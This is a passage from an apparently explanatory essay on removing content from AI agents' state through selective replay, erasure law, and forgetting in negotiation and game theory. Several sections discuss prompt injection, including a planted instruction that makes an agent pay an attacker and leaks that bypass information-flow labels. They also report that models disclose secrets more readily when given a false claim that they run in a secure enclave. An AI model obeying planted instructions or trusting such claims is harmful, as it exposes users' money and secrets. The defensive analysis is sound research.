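Training also undermines later replays, because the replay theorem compares two agents that use the same model. If the operator replays turns 4 to 10 on a model that has since been trained on the original session, the agent may match its formal twin exactly, yet the medical sentence could influence both through the weights. The operator therefore needs the weights from before that training as well as the old log.

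A provider can avoid most of this by waiting to train on transcripts until people have had time to object, and by recording which sessions went into which model. After training, that record at least shows which models may carry the influence.

### Clues that point to the same fact

Even an agent in exactly its twin's state may work out what the operator removed. Suppose 1% of travellers have the condition. The profile also mentions a weekly clinic appointment, which half of those with the condition have but only 1% of the others, and a diet followed by 60% of those with the condition and 10% of the others. If the two clues are independent within each group, the odds are

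$$\frac{1}{99} \times \frac{0.5}{0.01} \times \frac{0.6}{0.1} \approx 3$$

or a probability of about 75%. The twin reads the same clues and can draw the same conclusion, so exact removal permits it, though a traveller who wanted the agent not to know about the condition might well object.

To prevent the inference, a system has to delete or restrict facts that nobody objected to. Bemula includes requests to forget something that the user never said but that follows from at least two stored facts. It checks only whether the conclusion is gone, not whether the underlying facts remain, so a system can succeed by deleting facts the agent still needs, such as a clinic appointment it has to plan a trip around.

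Deleting a record may also leave a clue. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, found that deleting a record from a search database changed which other records came up, and that five queries were enough to detect this with 61.1% accuracy. Some change is unavoidable because another record takes the deleted one's place in the results, so the change doesn't prove that the database differs from one that never held the record. It may still help an observer who can compare results from before and after the deletion.

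One way to deal with clues is to keep more than the sensitive sentence out of long-term memory from the start. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, asked 146 people what they had told an AI assistant and later wanted it to forget. They sorted the answers into 15 categories, including emotionally vulnerable experiences, which lists of legally sensitive data tend to omit. Their system, Fence, lets a user choose categories in advance. When a conversation touches on one, the assistant can use the information at the time, but by default it saves nothing from that conversation to long-term memory. This keeps out clues in the same conversation, along with any harmless facts, but not clues in other conversations.

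## What a guarantee buys, and how another party could check it

The personnel office would probably be satisfied if the travel agent stopped mentioning the diagnosis and stopped acting on it. An operator whose agent has read a planted instruction faces an attacker who will try again, and an inventor negotiating with a competitor has to worry that the competitor may own the machine. These people need the content's influence removed to different degrees, and they differ even more in what they can check. An operator can inspect its own logs, but an outsider may have to rely on what the operator tells them.

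### After a detector has fired

When a detector flags a planted instruction, the operator can start a selective replay. Yao and colleagues also tested whether information-flow labels could contain the damage without repairing the agent's state. Their policy, modelled on FIDES, kept the target out of tool arguments that hold identifiers. The agents still leaked it in 92% to 100% of episodes, about as often as untreated agents, because they wrote it in free text instead. When Yao and colleagues added replay, no agent leaked the target.

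The comparison shows that labels don't clean a contaminated state, but because replay without labels also brought leakage to zero, it doesn't show that replay with labels works better than replay alone. The result also depends on the policy, since one that covered free text would have stopped more leaks but also more legitimate messages.

The argument for using both labels and replay depends on timing, which the experiment didn't measure. Suppose an agent reads a planted instruction at turn 4, pays the attacker at turn 6, and a detector fires at turn 9. Replay can rebuild everything the agent carries forward from turn 4, but it can't recover the money. A label that blocked payments after turn 4 could have prevented the loss.

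The value of exactness depends on the detector. Suppose the detector finds 90 of 100 planted instructions that would otherwise steer the agent. Exact replay then leaves 10 that still work. A repair that fails 14% of the time, roughly KVEraser's rate in its test with malicious skill files, leaves about 23. If the detector finds only 50, exact replay leaves 50 and the repair leaves 57, so the operator would gain more from a better detector than from a better repair.

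An operator under attack can at least remove more than necessary. The operator doesn't need to work out which sentence of a web page was hostile, because the software can drop the whole page and replay without it. The agent loses whatever was useful on the page, but removing too little would leave part of the attack in place.

Another problem is that the replayed agent, like its twin, has no record of the payment at turn 6. If the user asks, it will say that no money left the account. Somebody has to tell it about the payment without repeating the instruction that caused it. From then on its state will differ from the twin's, as it should, because it has to take into account a payment that did happen.

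### What the law asks for

In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lets a person require an organisation to erase "personal data concerning him or her without undue delay" on any of six grounds. These include that the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, that the processing was unlawful, and that the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal ground for processing it remains. The medical sentence could fall under the first two, and a home address that a user no longer wants the agent to use would fall under the third.

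People often want this only after they have shared something. Xu and colleagues collected 179 such incidents and note that the temporary chat modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can't help, because the user has to choose them at the start of a conversation.

Article 17 covers data and says nothing about influence. It doesn't require an organisation to behave as if it had never held the data. For the travel agent, a plain reading gives something like this:

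| What the session left behind | What Article 17 appears to require | What replay does |
|---|---|---|
| The medical sentence in the transcript | Erasure | Leaves it out of the new transcript, but needs the old one |
| The line "should stay close to medical care" | Erasure, since it still concerns the traveller's health | Has the agent write a new summary |
| Cached vectors | Unclear, but probably erasure if someone could recover the condition from them | Rebuilds them |
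| A plan that ranks hotels by distance from a hospital | Erasure, if it reveals something about the traveller's health | Has the agent plan again |
| The hotel booking | Probably nothing, as long as the trip needs a hotel | Nothing |

Exact removal therefore does more than the law requires, because it also removes preferences that reveal nothing about anyone. But it does not fully satisfy the law, because it applies only to the running agent and does not delete the old logs and back-ups.

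Approximate removal supports a weaker guarantee. For the European Data Protection Board's report *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), national regulators examined how organisations handle erasure and received answers from 764 of them. Many anonymise data instead of deleting it, and several regulators found that they do so with mixed success. Data count as anonymous only if nobody can identify the person any more. An edited KV cache would have to meet a similar test, and it might fail because a classifier can sometimes detect content from the vectors of later text. An operator that relied on such an edit would have to show that nobody could recover the diagnosis from that particular cache, which is harder than rebuilding the cache.

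Regulators have also begun to apply the right to agents. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance titled *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026). According to NAVEX's *A closer look at Spain's agentic AI and data protection guidance*, the AEPD asks organisations to control an agent's short-term and long-term memory, with procedures for searching, erasing and restricting its contents. On that reading, deleting an entry from the memory file would not be enough if the session continued with the same context.

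### The log that replay needs

Replay takes the recorded observations as its input, and the record of turn 4 contains the medical sentence. An operator that wants to be able to remove anything exactly must therefore keep a full log of every session, even sessions that never draw a complaint. RAND's security guidance, *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, however, recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory once a system no longer needs it. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports that the Spanish guidance treats logs as useful for audits but warns that excessive logging creates its own risks.

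The conflict is fairly easy to resolve once a request has arrived. The operator first stops the agent and restricts the old log. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, restricting data means keeping them without otherwise using them, and the EDPB suggests doing this while an organisation is still examining a request. The software then replays turns 4 to 10 without the sentence, which produces a new log that never contained it and can be used for any later replay. Finally, the operator deletes the old log from turn 4 onwards, the old cache and every snapshot taken after turn 3. The law allows one month to respond, or three in some cases, and the replay should take minutes.

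Deleting the old log also destroys the best evidence that the replay was correct, since checking it means comparing the old observations with the cleaned ones. An auditor could compare the two logs before the deletion and sign a statement of the result. Such a statement would help organisations follow the EDPB's recommendation to verify an erasure and be able to demonstrate it. This seems better than keeping only a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the deleted text, because anyone who knows the form of the sentence could compute the hash for each of a thousand conditions and see which one matches. Mixing a secret random number into the hash prevents this only while the number stays secret, and an auditor would need both the number and the deleted text to use the hash as evidence.

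The EDPB accepts that editing back-ups is not always advisable, because they protect data against attacks such as ransomware. In that case, it wants organisations to keep a list of erasure requests and reapply them to any system they restore. About half of the regulators had concerns about how organisations do this. For an agent, restoring last month's back-up would bring back the state of turn 10 with the sentence in it, and the operator would have to replay the session again or overwrite it with the repaired one. The list of requests should identify the session and turn but leave out the condition. If each source were encrypted with its own key, as Linera does for memories, deleting the key would also make the copy in the back-up unreadable.

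It is harder to decide how long to keep logs when nobody has asked for anything. The GDPR limits storage to what the purpose requires. If the operator deletes logs after 30 days, a traveller who objects on day 40 can no longer get an exact repair, and the operator has to discard everything the session left behind. Almost nothing is lost if the session was for a business trip that is now over, but an assistant that has built up a year of notes could have to start again. Keeping logs for a year would let the few people who need a replay get one, but the operator would also be holding sensitive records about everyone else.

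### What is lost with the content

Under the exceptions in Article 17, an organisation may keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or to establish or defend a legal claim, among other reasons. In its report, the EDPB criticises organisations that treat these exceptions as automatic instead of assessing each case. It also expects an organisation that lawfully refuses to erase data to apply safeguards, such as restricting the data or moving them to a separate system.

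This arrangement suits agents well because an operator can clean an agent without destroying the record. After an attack, the planted page is the main evidence of how the attacker got in, and deleting it would mostly help the attacker. The operator can seal the page and the original log in an archive for investigators, while the replayed agent continues in a state that never included them. Investigators may also want the original state, since they can only test why the agent obeyed by running it with the instruction still in place.

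Sometimes an agent would be safer if it kept a record of the attack, because a replayed agent is just as vulnerable to the same page as it was before. A warning like the one Claude Haiku 4.5 stored in Leong's experiment would help. The operator can keep that warning outside the model, for example in software that blocks the page, so that the agent's own state stays free of the page's influence.

### Selling a secret

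Forgetting can also be worth money to people who don't trust each other. For example, an inventor might offer a company a cheaper way to make batteries. The company can't tell what the method is worth until it has seen it, but once it has, Arrow's (1962) description of the buyer in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* applies: "he has in effect acquired it without cost". Patents help only partly, because using information tends to reveal it. Buyers may offer what such information is worth on average, which means underpaying for the best ideas.

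Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose having two AI agents, one for the inventor and one for the buyer, inspect an invention and negotiate its sale. Both agents run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer designed to be unreadable even to the computer's owner. If the agents agree, the software releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. If either agent walks away, the software deletes the session.

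In their model, an invention is worth $\omega$ with the buyer's investment and only $\alpha_0\omega$ if the inventor has to develop it alone. Without the TEE, the buyer would take anything it saw, so the inventor reveals nothing and gets $\alpha_0\omega$. With the TEE, the agents split the gain from cooperating equally, which gives the inventor

$$u_S = \alpha_0\omega + \tfrac{1}{2}(\omega - \alpha_0\omega) = \frac{1+\alpha_0}{2}\,\omega$$

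For an invention worth $1,000,000 and $\alpha_0 = 0.4$, the inventor gets $700,000 instead of $400,000, and the buyer gains $300,000 instead of nothing.

The model assumes that the buyer's side forgets everything if the talks fail. Suppose instead that the buyer could leave with knowledge worth $100,000, while the inventor's fallback stays at $400,000. The two sides have $500,000 left to split, so the inventor gets $650,000 and the buyer $350,000. A small leak lowers the inventor's price without preventing the deal. Approximate removal is therefore more acceptable here than in security, as long as the inventor can put a limit on the leak. If the buyer might have kept a complete copy, there is no limit, and the inventor will again reveal nothing.

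Even a perfect TEE reveals that the talks failed when they do. If the buyer's instructions to its agent are private, the buyer could tell it to walk away exactly when the method uses lithium. The buyer would then learn one bit in each negotiation without paying, and an inventor who agreed to many rounds could give away a lot of information.

With a zero-knowledge proof, an inventor can prove that an invention has a particular property without revealing anything else about it. But Stephenson and colleagues point out that the buyer has to know which properties to ask about. For example, a buyer who expects a forklift could receive an elephant if the only property proved was that it can lift 10,000 pounds.

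### A player who can forget

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) uses an imaginary pill, X, to model forgetting in game theory. It describes a game by its histories, the possible sequences of moves so far. An information set is a group of histories that a player can't tell apart when choosing a move. Standard theory assumes perfect recall, which means that a player who can tell two histories apart can still do so later in the game.

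The pill makes the information sets coarser. Write $I(h)$ for the information set that contains history $h$ in the original game, $I^X(h)$ for the one in the game with the pill, and $h\setminus X$ for the same history without the act of taking it. Then for any two histories $h$ and $h'$,

$$I^X(h) \ne I^X(h') \;\Rightarrow\; I(h\setminus X) \ne I(h'\setminus X)$$

wherever the player has taken the pill in both. Anything the player can still tell apart after the pill, they could also tell apart without it, so the pill can merge groups but never split them. What the player has forgotten also stays forgotten.

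Suppose the battery method uses either lithium or sodium, and the buyer learns which by inspecting it. If the buyer then refuses the deal and takes the pill, the lithium and sodium histories fall into the same information set. A strategy assigns one set of probabilities to each information set, so the buyer's later moves can't depend on which metal the method uses. This is the same kind of guarantee as noninterference. In the sale that Schlegel and Sun describe, the buyer pays first, inspects the information, and gets the money back only after taking the pill.

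Unlike the twin, who has no idea there was anything to forget, the forgetful player remembers taking the pill, and the other players see them take it. A visible gap in memory can reveal a medical secret, but it is essential in bargaining, because forgetting changes the other side's behavior only if they know about it.

One of their examples is a bargain over a carpet, which is worth $12,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller asks for $10,000 and the buyer offers $4,000. Each believes that the other is, with probability $\pi$, a stubborn type who will never move. With ordinary memory, both pretend to be stubborn and wait for the other to give in. The probability that a given side has conceded by time $t$ is

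$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-\beta t/3}, \qquad t < T = -\frac{3\ln \pi}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ measures impatience. The 3 comes from the prices, since giving in earns either side $2,000 and winning earns it $6,000 more. If $\pi$ is 5% and $\beta$ is 0.1 per day, the haggling can last up to 90 days. A side that is willing to give in at any moment can't expect more from waiting than from giving in at once, so each expects $2,000. Together they expect $4,000 out of a possible $10,000, and delay eats up the rest.

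Now the buyer takes the pill in front of the seller and forgets how long the haggling has lasted. The buyer offers $4,000 every time. The seller accepts immediately, because the buyer won't remember any refusals and so won't raise the offer in response to them. The buyer gains $8,000, and the seller still gets $2,000. Schlegel and Sun construct this outcome for the case where only the buyer has the pill, but they don't show that it is the only possible one.

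Forgetting customers can also earn a shop more money. In an example from Wei Dai, a shop sells a product to the same person on two days, and the most that person would pay each day is the same amount, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A shop that remembers its customers would raise the price for anyone who bought on the first day. Customers foresee this and some delay buying, so the shop charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 to those who bought and 0.3 to those who didn't. People who value the product at 0.6 or more buy on both days, and those who value it between 0.3 and 0.6 buy only on the second, for an average revenue of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45. A shop that provably forgets its customers charges 0.5 on both days and earns an average of 0.5.

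### The price of deciding without memory

An agent that forgets by design also has to make decisions without what it forgot. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, study how well it can do so. One of their small examples has three decisions that look identical to the agent. Leaving at the third pays 10, never leaving pays 1, and leaving earlier pays nothing. An agent with a memory continues twice, leaves and collects 10. An agent that can't tell the decisions apart must continue with the same probability $x$ each time, so it expects

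$$U(x) = x^3 + 10x^2(1-x)$$

The best it can do is continue with probability 20/27, which gives about 1.83. It has to randomise because always continuing gives 1 and always leaving gives 0.

Their privacy example is a system that looks for blood donors. People may share their medical history only if the system forgets everyone it finds unsuitable. The test version resembles the game Battleship, except that the player remembers hits and forgets misses. Such a system may approach the same unsuitable person twice, because a record of the refusal would contain information about that person's health.

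Finding the best strategy is also hard. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer finished on 17 of the 61 test problems. A faster method succeeded on 55, but it only finds a strategy that no small change would improve, which can be far from the best one.

### Why a test cannot find a hidden copy

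All these bargains require the other side to believe that the forgetting took place, but no test of an agent's behaviour can show that its operator has kept no copy of the old state. A dishonest operator can carry out a perfect replay, let the outsider question the clean agent, and keep the old state on another disk. The clean agent's answers have the same probabilities whether or not that disk exists, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest operators will catch only 5% of dishonest ones, however many questions the outsider asks.

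Only evidence about the machine can distinguish the two cases. A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps a program and its data in an isolated area of the hardware, called an enclave, that the computer's owner and operating system aren't supposed to be able to read or change. Intel, AMD and ARM all have versions of this. Language models can run this way too. Schlegel and Sun cite measurements in which confidential computing on NVIDIA's Hopper chips slowed them down by at most 7%.

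Remote attestation lets an outsider check the isolation. The chip computes a hash of the program in the enclave and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of code they have read. If both checks pass, they know that a genuine chip is running this code, and they can encrypt their secret so that only this enclave can decrypt it. If the code never writes the secret anywhere else and deletes it after a failed negotiation, there should be no hidden copy.

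This works only if the secret was never readable outside the enclave. The inventor can arrange that from the start, but the traveller can't, because the personnel office had the diagnosis before the travel agent did. An attestation from the agent's machine doesn't cover the office's files, the hotel's booking system or the manager's inbox.

Attestation also identifies a program without showing that the program is correct. If the replay software overlooks a memory file, the chip will still sign the software's hash. The owner also still controls what reaches the enclave. They could fail to deliver a request to forget, which is one reason to delete by default, as NDAI does when an agreed time runs out. They could also save the enclave's encrypted state before the deletion and later restart from it. Schlegel and Sun point to one-time programs, which run once and then destroy their secrets, as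 a way to prevent such restarts, but practical versions themselves rely on TEEs.

The hardware can fail too. Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves through side channels such as cache timing, memory access patterns, and speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether it needs them. Physical access to the machine can allow other attacks, and an attacker who obtained the signing key could forge attestations. In a negotiation, the machine's owner may have a reason to attack it.

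Stephenson and colleagues turn this weakness into a limit on how valuable a secret may be. The inventor splits the secret so that reading it takes $k$ enclaves from different providers. If each break-in has a probability $p$ of detection, and a provider who is caught loses $C$, the providers have no reason to collude as long as

$$\omega \le \Phi = \frac{k\,\big(1-(1-p)^k\big)}{(1-p)^k}\,C$$

With a 20% chance of detection, a single enclave protects a secret worth up to a quarter of the penalty, and three enclaves protect a secret worth up to almost 2.9 times the penalty. For a more valuable invention, the inventor should reveal only a part worth $\Phi$. But the formula holds only if detections are independent. If all three providers use the same chip and someone finds a flaw that leaves no trace, splitting the secret adds little protection.

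A final difficulty is that the agents have to act on the evidence. A language model computes the same function inside a TEE as outside it, so it learns where it is running only from text in its context, and whoever controls the context can put a false claim there. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to answer a buyer's questions about an invention and had another model score how much they revealed, from 0 to 1. No real TEE was involved, only statements and tool results about one:

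| What the model learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not running in a TEE | 0.303 |
| It is running in a TEE | 0.445 |
| The same claim, and the attestation passed | 0.468 |
| The same claim, and the attestation failed | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim raised disclosure by almost half, which an attacker could exploit. All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation than after the claim alone, but a passed attestation had no consistent effect. It led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reveal far more (0.640 instead of 0.237), while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each revealed about 71% less, perhaps because the mere mention of a check made them more cautious. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, models that could negotiate under NDAI rules formed fewer and weaker alliances than models that could not.

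These models are no longer the newest, and a model may hold back for reasons other than distrust. Still, the people on each side would do better to leave the check to ordinary software than to their agents. The software can verify the signature and compare the hash before it gives an agent the secret.
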